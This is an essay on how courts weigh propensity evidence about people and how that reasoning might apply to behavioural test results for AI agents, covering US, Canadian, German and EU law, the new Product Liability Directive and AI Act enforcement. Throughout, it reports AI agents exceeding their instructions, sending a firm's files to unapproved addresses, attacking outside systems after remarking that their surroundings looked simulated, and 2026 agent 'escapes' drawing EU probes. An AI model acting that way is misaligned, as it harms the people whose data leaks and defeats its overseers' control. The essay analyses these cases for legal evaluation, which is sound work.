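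A court deciding whether to order an AI agent switched off could use the same three requirements. A tester who reports only that the agent is "high risk" has not said whether it leaks files or merely wastes money, how often it would do so in a month of ordinary work, or whether an upload monitor would solve the problem. The third requirement is much easier to meet for software, because a tester can run the agent with the monitor on. Most of the numerical tools for people rely on facts that no treatment can change, such as criminal history and age at first offence.

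### Offender profiles

In *State v. Loebach* (1981), Minnesota prosecutors charged a father with killing his baby son. An expert described the typical "battering parent", and other witnesses testified that the father had many of the traits. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use such a profile unless the defendant raises the subject, but it upheld the conviction because of the other evidence. In *State v. Cavallo* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court excluded similar evidence offered by the defence. A man accused of rape wanted a psychiatrist to testify that he lacked the traits of a rapist. The court rejected the testimony under the Frye test because psychiatrists had not generally accepted that rapists share traits which an examination can detect.

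Profiles of this kind can also fit many more non-offenders than offenders. Suppose that 80 per cent of battering parents were beaten as children, that 20 per cent of other parents were too, and that one parent in 100 is a batterer. Among 10,000 parents, 80 batterers and 1,980 others would fit the profile, so a parent who fits it has about a 4 per cent chance of being a batterer. Researchers who study only known offenders never count the 1,980. The same mistake is easy to make with AI incidents. An expert may notice that agents which attacked outside systems had first remarked that their surroundings looked simulated. This is of little use until somebody counts how often agents make the same remark and then behave properly.

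American courts do admit some profiles. In *Diaz v. United States* (2024), border officers found drugs in a woman's car and she said she had not known about them. An expert testified that most drug couriers know what they are carrying. The Supreme Court allowed this testimony because the expert gave no opinion about whether she knew. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, saw no real difference between saying that most couriers know and saying that she knew. Slobogin agrees with the majority because jurors will fall back on their own stereotypes without such testimony, but he points out that nobody explained how the expert knew what most couriers know.

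Canadian judges ask whether a profile is distinctive. In the leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Mohan* (1994), a doctor was accused of sexually assaulting four teenage patients. His psychiatrist was prepared to testify that the offender must belong to a small group, such as paedophiles or sexual psychopaths, and that the doctor did not. The trial judge had to decide whether the profile was "in common use as a reliable indicator of membership in a distinctive group" or only the expert's personal opinion. *The Admissibility of Expert Evidence in Canada* explains that scientists must have developed a standard profile of the person who commits this type of offence, and that the record did not show that they had done so for either group. Under this rule, prosecutors may not offer evidence of disposition at all.

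The trait must also be uncommon. *Expert Evidence of the Accused's Disposition* (2017) quotes an earlier Canadian ruling, *Robertson*, that a mere disposition to violence is too common to mark out an abnormal group. An AI agent's tendency to exceed its instructions would probably also be too common, since the incidents of 2026 involved agents from more than one developer. A habit of sending files to one particular site after one particular error message might be uncommon enough, because few other suspects would have it.

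### Personality tests in *People v. Stoll*

The leading American case on personality tests is *People v. Stoll*, decided by the Supreme Court of California in 1989. Four adults had stood trial in Bakersfield for sexually abusing seven boys, and the case concerned two of them, Margie Grafton and Timothy Palomo. Grafton's lawyer called a psychologist, Roger Mitchell, who had used two standard questionnaires. The main one, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), contained 566 statements to mark true or false, and included "validity scales" meant to catch people who lie or try to look virtuous. Grafton filled it in alone in jail, and Mitchell then interviewed her for two hours. He concluded that she had a normal personality with no sign of sexual deviance, and was unlikely to have committed the crimes.

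On cross-examination Mitchell admitted that one of his own patients, an acknowledged child molester, had scored in the normal range. He knew of no studies that had looked for normal results among known abusers. The trial judge excluded his opinion because the defence had not shown general acceptance under *People v. Kelly*.

The state's Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to two and reversed the convictions of Grafton and Palomo. It held that a defendant may use expert opinion as evidence of good character, and that *Kelly* did not apply. The court reasoned that *Kelly* covers techniques new to science and the law, while the MMPI dated from 1943 and California courts had long heard experts who relied on it. It also reasoned that *Kelly* is meant for methods that seem to produce a definite truth which the expert merely reports. Mitchell had plainly used his own judgement, and the court trusted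 jurors to treat it as one person's opinion. Excluding his testimony mattered because the boys' accounts conflicted and no physical evidence supported them.

*People v. Ruiz*, a later California appeal ruling, calls it settled that such opinions may help to show that a person "was or was not likely to have committed a particular act". John Stoll was freed in 2004, after several of his accusers, by then grown men, took back their testimony. Mitchell may well have been right about Grafton, but one correct opinion doesn't show how accurate the test is, and a jury in 1985 had no way to know whether the opinion was correct.

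In his dissent, Chief Justice Lucas accepted that psychologists use the MMPI to diagnose and treat patients, but said that using it to exclude a suspect from a class of offenders was new. He compared the result to a "personality print", offered as prosecutors offer fingerprints or blood samples, and the validity scales to a lie detector. In his view the defence first had to show that experts accept the tests for this purpose.

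The dissent is more persuasive on the point that matters most for AI. The majority's second reason favours experts who rely more on impressions. In an AI case, a tester who reads 50 transcripts and calls the agent trustworthy could argue that *Kelly* does not apply to a mere opinion, while a tester who measures a grading model's errors and reports a corrected rate might have to prove that the method is generally accepted. Slobogin would reverse this preference, because judges can check a method that produces numbers but can do little to check intuition.

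The majority's first reason does not help AI evaluators, because many AI evaluations were created after the start of the lawsuits in which parties might offer them.

### A clinical tool used as proof

Penile plethysmography measures a man's physical arousal in response to sexual images or sounds. Clinics use it to track sex offenders' progress in treatment. Defendants have offered it as proof that they lack a deviant interest, but American courts have mostly excluded it. In *United States v. Powers* (1995), a father accused of raping his daughter wanted to present a normal result. The federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states upheld its exclusion under the Daubert test for scientific evidence, after the government showed that plethysmography had no accepted standards and that most incest offenders who deny their guilt produce normal results.

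The Supreme Court of Canada gave the fullest reasoning in *R. v. J.-L.J.* (2000). The accused was charged with sexually assaulting two boys aged between three and five. A psychiatrist, Édouard Beltrami, had given him several tests, including plethysmography, and was ready to testify that the accused's personality was incompatible with a predisposition to such offences. The trial judge excluded the evidence and convicted him, Quebec's appeal court ordered a new trial, and the Supreme Court restored the conviction.

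Justice Binnie accepted that the technique was not new, but Beltrami was using it "for a novel purpose". A level of reliability that is useful in therapy is not necessarily enough to identify or exclude a suspect. Therapists already know that their patient is an offender and use the technique to see whether treatment is working, while a court has to decide whether the accused is an offender at all. Binnie also wanted closer scrutiny because the opinion came close to deciding the case. If only a member of a distinctive group could have committed the crime and the accused is not a member, he must be innocent.

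Developers mostly build AI evaluations to find faults and decide what to fix, which is closer to clinical work than to forensic work. A test that misses half of an agent's unauthorised transfers can still be useful to an engineer, who fixes whatever it finds. If the developer offers the same test as evidence that the agent did not send the firm's files, that miss rate makes it too unreliable. Binnie also required that nobody assemble a profile for the purpose of one case, which would be a problem for a party whose tester wrote the scenarios after the lawsuit began.

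### Predictions of dangerousness

Experts predict violence in three main ways. In a clinical assessment, the expert considers whatever seems relevant and reaches a conclusion. In structured professional judgement, the expert considers a fixed list of factors but still decides what to conclude from them. An actuarial tool uses fixed factors and weights to calculate a score, then gives the number of people with similar scores who went on to reoffend.

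*Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983) shows the first method at its worst. A Texas jury had convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, and could sentence him to death only if it found he would probably commit further violence. Prosecutors called two psychiatrists who had never examined him. One of them, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that psychiatrists' long-term predictions of violence were wrong about two times in three. The Court upheld the sentence. It observed that nobody claimed psychiatrists were always wrong, only most of the time, and it relied on the adversarial process to "separate the wheat from the chaff" (quoted in Slobogin). Texas executed Barefoot in 1984, and the Association later expelled Grigson.

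Static-99 is an actuarial tool with ten items, including the offender's age, his earlier sexual offences and whether any victim was a stranger. Prosecutors use it in about 20 states that can confine sex offenders after their sentences end. Courts in several *Frye* states have accepted it or tools like it. Washington's Supreme Court did so in 2003 in *In re Detention of Thorell*. The Illinois Supreme Court did the same in 2004 in *In re Commitment of Simons*, finding that professionals who assess sexually violent offenders generally accept actuarial assessment. In *People v. Therrian* (2003), a California appeal court held that Static-99 did not need *Kelly* review.

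Choosing that group of professionals made the question easy to answer, because people who assess offenders for a living are likely to accept the tools used in their field. Professional evaluators of AI would likely do the same.

Static-99's risk estimates also went out of date. The original figures gave the highest-scoring group a 39 per cent chance of a new sexual conviction within five years. Offenders in newer samples reoffended less often, and the developers replaced the figures around 2009. An expert who kept using the old ones would have overstated the danger even if they scored offenders correctly.

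The third well-known case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), concerned a commercial tool called COMPAS. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to charges arising from a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the company kept secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that the score must not decide whether a person goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings to judges, including one that nobody had yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population.

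Slobogin objects that the court identified the problem but still let judges use the score. A tool tested on one population may be wrong about another, and the trade-secret ruling made it harder for Loomis to find out whether this one was. A judge who admits an AI evaluation of a different version of the system "for what it is worth", with a warning attached, would be doing what the court did in *Loomis*.

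American courts generally admit psychological testimony. *The Impact of Daubert on the Admissibility of Behavioral Science Testimony* (Fradella, Fogarty and O'Neill, 2003) reviewed federal cases after 1993 and noted that judges had continued to admit psychological evidence, some of which should have failed the Daubert test.

### How often the predictions come true

Researchers usually score a risk tool by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Slobogin gives a general range of 0.65 to 0.80, including for clinical judgement.

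In 2009, Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon combined 118 samples covering 45,398 sex offenders from 16 countries. Their results convert to an AUC of about 0.68 for actuarial tools designed to predict sexual reoffending and about 0.62 for unstructured professional judgement. Experts often adjust an actuarial score for the individual, but according to Slobogin these adjustments frequently make it less accurate, partly because the experts count the same facts twice.

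A risk assessment tool can have a fair AUC and still produce many false alarms. In 2012, Seena Fazel and colleagues reviewed 73 samples covering 24,827 people. Of the people rated moderate or high risk for violence, only 41 per cent went on to commit a violent offence. Of those rated moderate or high risk for sexual offences, only 23 per cent reoffended. The tools were much better at identifying people who would not reoffend, since 91 per cent of those rated low risk for violence and 93 per cent of those rated low risk for sexual offences did not.

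The false alarms happen mostly because the offence is rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 released prisoners will reoffend, and that a tool flags 70 per cent of them and 30 per cent of the others. It flags 70 people who will reoffend and 270 who won't, so about one flagged person in five reoffends. Low-risk ratings also look accurate because most people don't reoffend, whatever the tool predicts. Similarly, a developer's finding that its agent behaved well in 99 per cent of cases may reflect the rarity of bad behaviour more than the quality of the test.

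An expert must also add something to what jurors could work out themselves. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people without training predicted reoffending correctly 62 per cent of the time, and the COMPAS risk tool 65 per cent. Slobogin objects that the participants saw a few facts already known to be predictive and learned after each answer whether they were right. In a follow-up study by Lin and colleagues, people without that feedback did much worse than an actuarial tool. Given more detailed case files as well, they did barely better than chance. Judges likewise work with detailed files and rarely learn how their predictions turned out.

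These figures cannot be compared directly with OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT, which predicted rates instead of ranking individuals. The figures rest on far more evidence, though, because researchers have followed tens of thousands of people for years after their assessments.

Slobogin would limit what experts may say. An actuarial expert could testify that the defendant shares certain characteristics with a group, and that a given percentage range of that group commits a specified offence within a specified period without a specified intervention. The expert could not use terms such as "high risk" without tying them to numbers. For the agent in the invented case, a tester could say that this version sent files out in 11 of 300 runs when the approved server refused them and the instructions did not require permission. The tester could not say that the agent "is likely to leak files".

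### People and AI systems compared

| | A person | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Does a bar apply? | Yes at an American trial, with exceptions; not when the hearing is about future danger | Probably not, if "person" has its ordinary meaning; Rule 403 still applies |
| Who may raise the subject? | Usually the defendant first, in a criminal case; the accuser in sexual-offence cases | Either side, at any time |
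| How does a party prove the trait? | Reputation or opinion; specific acts mainly under the exceptions | Counts of specific acts in tests; expert opinion, if reliable |
| Can someone retest the subject? | Only roughly, since people remember the first test | Yes, hundreds of times, if the version still exists |
| Does the subject know about the test? | Almost always; some questionnaires try to detect faking | Sometimes; no standard correction exists |
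| Can someone alter the subject? | Slowly, through age or treatment | In days, and the developer who does it may be a party |
| What is the risk of prejudice? | High, because jurors may punish a bad record | Lower for a bare rate; high for labels borrowed from human psychology |

### Should AI evidence get in more easily?

A claimant has a good argument that behavioural evaluations of an AI agent should be admitted more easily than propensity evidence about a person, partly because the agent has no liberty to lose. Repeated runs of an identical copy also reveal far more about the agent than Grigson knew about Barefoot, and they largely remove Slobogin's worry about tools developed on people unlike the defendant.

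The defendant's resources sometimes support the same conclusion. Slobogin doubts that cross-examination can expose bad risk evidence, because most of the defendants are poor and cannot hire their own experts. A large AI developer can hire several experts and rerun the claimant's test within a week. If the adversarial process can expose unreliable evidence, as *Barefoot* assumed, it should do so when the defendant is a large developer.

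This argument is weaker than it looks because it compares evidence offered for different purposes. Courts have been most willing to accept risk predictions when the legal question is about the future. *Barefoot* and *Loomis* therefore support admitting evaluations when a court is considering whether to switch an agent off, but not using them to prove that the agent sent particular files one night. *Loebach*, *Cavallo* and *Mohan* are closer comparisons for a disputed past act. Courts rejected expert evidence of disposition in all three cases, and in two of them the accused had offered it in his own defence. A company defending a claim for money can hardly expect more leniency than an accused person.

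The human cases also show how weak evidence becomes established. Once the Illinois court had found actuarial tools generally accepted, later defendants there had little chance of reopening the question, however much the figures changed. Jurors may also hear only one expert from each side, even if nearly the whole field agrees with one of them. Slobogin calls for an independent body to check each risk method once for a whole state, so that the judge would decide only whether the expert applied it properly. This could work for grading models and published sets of scenarios, but not for an agent's measured rate, which would need checking again after every update.

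A judge could admit a plain rate from a closely matched test more readily than a behavioural profile, which could be held to the standard in *Mohan*. The party offering the profile would have to show that researchers use it as a reliable sign of the conduct in dispute, and not only to compare models.

The case for caution is strongest when the evidence could help convict a person. Suppose prosecutors charge the employee in the invented case with taking the files, and offer the developer's 1,000 clean runs to show that the agent did not take them. With only two suspects, evidence that clears the agent incriminates the employee. Rule 404 would not exclude the runs. The employee probably cannot afford to repeat them, and the developer has its own reasons for wanting the agent cleared. A judge should hold the runs to at least the standard that Binnie applied to Beltrami's tests, which the accused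 had offered in his own defence.

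## How do European courts and regulators weigh such evidence?

A German judge hearing the invented case could consider the claimant's 12 transfers in 400 runs, the developer's 1,000 clean runs and the employee's earlier thefts. German law, like most legal systems in continental Europe, lets the judge consider almost anything relevant and decide how much weight to give it, a principle lawyers call free evaluation of evidence. Germany has no civil juries, no general ban on propensity evidence and no Daubert hearing to decide whether an expert may testify. English civil judges work in a similar way when they sit without a jury, as in the Getty case, although England keeps its bad-character rules for criminal trials.

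### Free evaluation in Germany

Under section 286 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, the court decides according to its free conviction whether an allegation is true and must give its reasons in the judgment. A party can appeal on the ground that the reasons are illogical or conflict with established scientific knowledge. If a tester used the wrong version of the agent, an American lawyer might ask the judge to exclude the test results, but a German lawyer would argue that the judge should give them little weight.

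The German judge could hear about both suspects' records. The main exception is that a court may not hold a conviction against someone once it has been, or should have been, deleted from the federal register. This gives the employee a fresh start after a period that depends on the sentence.

In 1998 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a lie-detector test was completely unsuitable as evidence. In 1999 it set minimum standards for psychologists who assess whether a witness is telling the truth. They must assume the statement is untrue until that assumption no longer fits the facts. Both were criminal cases, but the 1999 method would suit an expert on AI agents, who could start by assuming the employee sent the files, then check whether the traces from that night rule this out.

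The standard of proof is also higher in Germany than in an American civil trial. In the *Anastasia* case (1970), the Federal Court of Justice required enough certainty to silence doubts without completely excluding them. A German judge who thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent sent the files should therefore find for the developer.

German judges accept a form of prima facie proof when events typically follow a certain course. In a rear-end collision, for example, the court assumes that the rear driver was careless until that driver shows a serious possibility of another explanation. A transfer rate of 3 per cent is not a typical course of events. An agent that sent its files out in 395 of 400 runs when the usual server was down would come much closer, provided the server was also down on the night in question.

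### The court's own expert

A German court usually appoints one expert. The judge writes the question and tells the expert which disputed facts to assume. Each side can challenge the expert for bias, send written objections and ask questions at a hearing. A report from a party's own tester counts as part of that party's argument, but the judge must deal with any contradiction between it and the court expert's findings.

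This procedure could replace two incompatible sets of test runs with one. The expert could run the March release with the instructions and permissions from the night in question, and the parties would argue mainly about how to word the question put to the expert. The expert might answer "Does the agent tend to send files out?" with a behavioural profile, but could give a rate if asked "How often does the March release send files to an unapproved address when the approved server refuses them?"

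The drawback is that the judge depends heavily on one expert. Few people know how to test AI agents, and many of them have worked for developers. An American jury that hears an expert from each side at least learns where they disagree.

### Rulings from the EU's Court of Justice

The Court of Justice also evaluates evidence freely. In *Salzgitter Mannesmann v Commission* (2007), a cartel case, it let the European Commission rely on a document from an informant whom the Commission refused to name. The anonymity could reduce the document's weight but did not make it inadmissible.

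In *Boston Scientific* (2015), a manufacturer had found that a sealing component in some of its pacemakers might wear out. The Court held that a judge could treat every pacemaker in the affected group as defective without proof that a particular patient's device had the fault. Copies of a model version are more alike than pacemakers from one production line, so a claimant could argue that tests of one copy prove a defect in all of them. But the Court stressed that patients' lives depended on the devices, and it may not extend the ruling to office software.

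*Sanofi Pasteur* (2017) concerned a man who developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination. Medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court held that a judge could still find a defect and a causal link from specific and consistent evidence, including a significant number of similar reported cases, but it barred any fixed rule that such facts always prove the link.

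### Who can use the new Product Liability Directive?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, including those that supply software through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

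The firm in the invented case could not claim under the Directive. Only natural persons can, and the damage to data it covers is limited to the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Leaked files are neither destroyed nor corrupted. The firm would have to sue for breach of contract or negligence under national law.

One of the firm's customers might have a claim, though, if the March release dated from 2027, the files included her medical records, and she developed a diagnosed anxiety disorder after the records appeared online. The Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. She would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her illness, so she would face the same question of whether the agent or the employee sent the files.

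### Disclosure orders

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The customer's expert could meet this threshold by running the agent a few hundred times and showing that it sends files out when a server refuses them. These tests need no inside information, so they would help to avoid the circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. A defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, which might include the expert's unsuccessful tests.

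Germany had allowed disclosure orders only in a few fields, such as patents and cartel damages. Its new Product Liability Act also lets courts order third parties, including suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). A company may have to compile documents from information it already holds. If the parties dispute how secret the material is, the court can appoint an expert to examine it in a separate procedure, where only the other parties' lawyers have access. This procedure would suit evaluation transcripts, which developers want to keep off the web.

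If the woman sued a company that had built the agent on another developer's model, that developer would be a third party. It could refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal would not create a presumption against the company she sued. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, proposed an explicit ban on fishing expeditions, but the final Act does not contain one.

Developers may also have less protection for tests that their lawyers commission. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that many member states do not treat communications with in-house lawyers as privileged.

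### Presumptions of defect and causation

The Directive lets courts presume some of what the claimant must prove, and the defendant can rebut each presumption.

If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product is defective. A developer that withheld its server-failure transcripts would have to rebut that presumption. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a developer that had deleted the March release could say that it had nothing to hand over.

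The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. A missed evaluation under a voluntary code would not by itself trigger this presumption.

An obvious malfunction in ordinary use has the same effect. This would help the woman if a log showed the agent uploading her records to a stranger, but without such a log she must first prove that the agent uploaded them.

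*Causation.* Test results could matter most here. Once the woman has proved a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". The 300 runs with the refusing server could prove the defect, and one would expect such a defect to cause a leak of customers' files. She might then win without proving what happened that night. The developer would probably have to prove that the defect did not cause the leak, because German law does not usually let a party defeat a statutory presumption only by raising doubt.

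The developer would argue that dishonest employees just as typically cause leaks, and that the presumption should apply only if there is some sign that the defect was operating that night, such as a server failure. This seems the better reading where the claimant can get the server's records. The provision is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

*Excessive difficulty.* A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof despite disclosure and shows that what she has to prove is likely. The Directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology that can create such difficulties. The 75 per cent probability that would fail under the ordinary German standard might be enough here. The developer would reply that a claimant who can run its agent 400 times does not face excessive difficulty in proving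 a defect. That argument is weaker on causation, because more runs cannot recover the lost logs.

### Updates and later fixes

The Directive has no equivalent of Rule 407, and it includes recalls and other safety interventions among the circumstances a court considers. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists, so the June release is weak evidence of a defect on its own. However, comparing the two versions could show what the developer changed and why.

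A developer that can still update its software generally cannot escape liability by showing that the software became defective after release. It can, however, argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That argument would largely fail if a claimant's tester found the fault in 400 runs using methods that existed while the developer still controlled the agent. Finland does not allow this defence, according to Reed Smith.

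### Which countries have adopted it?

Member states had to put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many looked likely to be late. Reed Smith listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished in late summer. Germany published its Act on 27 October, and Latvia's parliament adopted a law two days later (Saeima, *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*). A committee of the Swedish parliament backed a bill on 19 November that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026).

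Other countries were further behind. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted 13 states without significant progress, including France and Spain, though it also listed Lithuania as unfinished.

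A claimant in a country that has missed the deadline for implementing the Directive cannot normally rely on it against a private company. The national court must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as possible, and the claimant may be able to sue the state for the delay. National laws also differ. Finland and Sweden drop the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which may make the presumption easier to obtain.

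In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission proposed treating software and AI as products in October 2026. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Northern Ireland must implement the EU rules in any case.

### Propensity in the AI Act's code of practice

The EU's AI Act allows the Commission to act before an AI system has harmed anyone. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, apply to those with "systemic risk", whose providers must evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

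Signatories to the code must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also consider a model's propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate, as well as its capabilities. The code also lists "lawlessness" as a propensity, defining it partly by the legal duties of a person in the same position. Lawlessness in this sense is close to what Anderson calls a character trait.

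The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". Signatories must generally use state-of-the-art methods and estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk. They must also bring in independent evaluators, but the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes an exemption for a model "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by benchmark performance. UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra are a reason for caution about judging a model by its predecessors.

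GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories also describe in their reports how they intend the model to behave. The Commission can judge test results against that description. A claimant could also use such a report against the developer, but the chapter covers models, not AI systems, so results from a model tested without the office agent's tools and instructions may fit the claimant's case poorly.

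### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

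After the summer's agent incidents, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson for the Commission said it had only asked for information.

The companies may reply that the AI Act does not cover models still in testing. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

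The Commission could use evaluations to restrict a model or to fine its provider. It can restrict a model based on its own tests if they raise a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. To impose a fine, it must show that the provider intentionally or negligently broke a duty. A bad test result does not prove this by itself, since the duty is to assess and reduce risks, not to build a model that never misbehaves. The Commission would want to show that a competent evaluation would have revealed the danger, or that the provider saw the result and did too little. The provider's test plans and internal emails may be more useful for this than the rate at which the model misbehaved in tests.

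### An appeal against a fine

A provider can challenge a fine in the EU's General Court, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. They assess whether the decision was lawful on the facts at the time, so evaluations that find no harmful behaviour in a later model would not undo a finding that the provider had neglected its duties.

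No hearsay rule would exclude a UK AISI report or a transcript, and the judges would mainly consider whether it was reliable and supported the decision. They can examine evidence closely. In *Intel* (2022), the General Court went customer by customer through the Commission's calculations of whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's rebates. It found them flawed and annulled a €1.06 billion competition fine, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2024. A developer could challenge the Commission's scenarios, graders and scoring rules in the same way.

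The Commission also lost a case about a prediction, *Tetra Laval* (2005). It had blocked a merger because it expected the combined company to use its strength in carton packaging to win customers for its plastic-bottle machines. The Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence for a forecast is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. Courts would probably apply the same test to a forecast that a model will attack outside systems.

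### Future risk and past events

To restrict a model, the European Commission needs to know how often the model is likely to misbehave, how many people use it and how much damage each failure could do. It does not have to prove who sent particular files, whereas a woman suing over her medical records has to know whether an AI agent or an employee was responsible for sending them.

The developer's 1,000 clean runs on the March release would help it in the woman's lawsuit. But those runs don't rule out a leak rate of 0.3 per cent, which could mean 30 leaks a night across 10,000 firms. A regulator could reasonably refuse to accept that risk.

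The regulator also has more freedom in choosing tests, and can use a scenario that matches no known incident as long as it could plausibly arise. But a restriction has to be proportionate, because it affects every customer who uses the model properly. If an upload monitor would stop nearly all the leaks, the Commission would find it hard to justify taking the model off the market.
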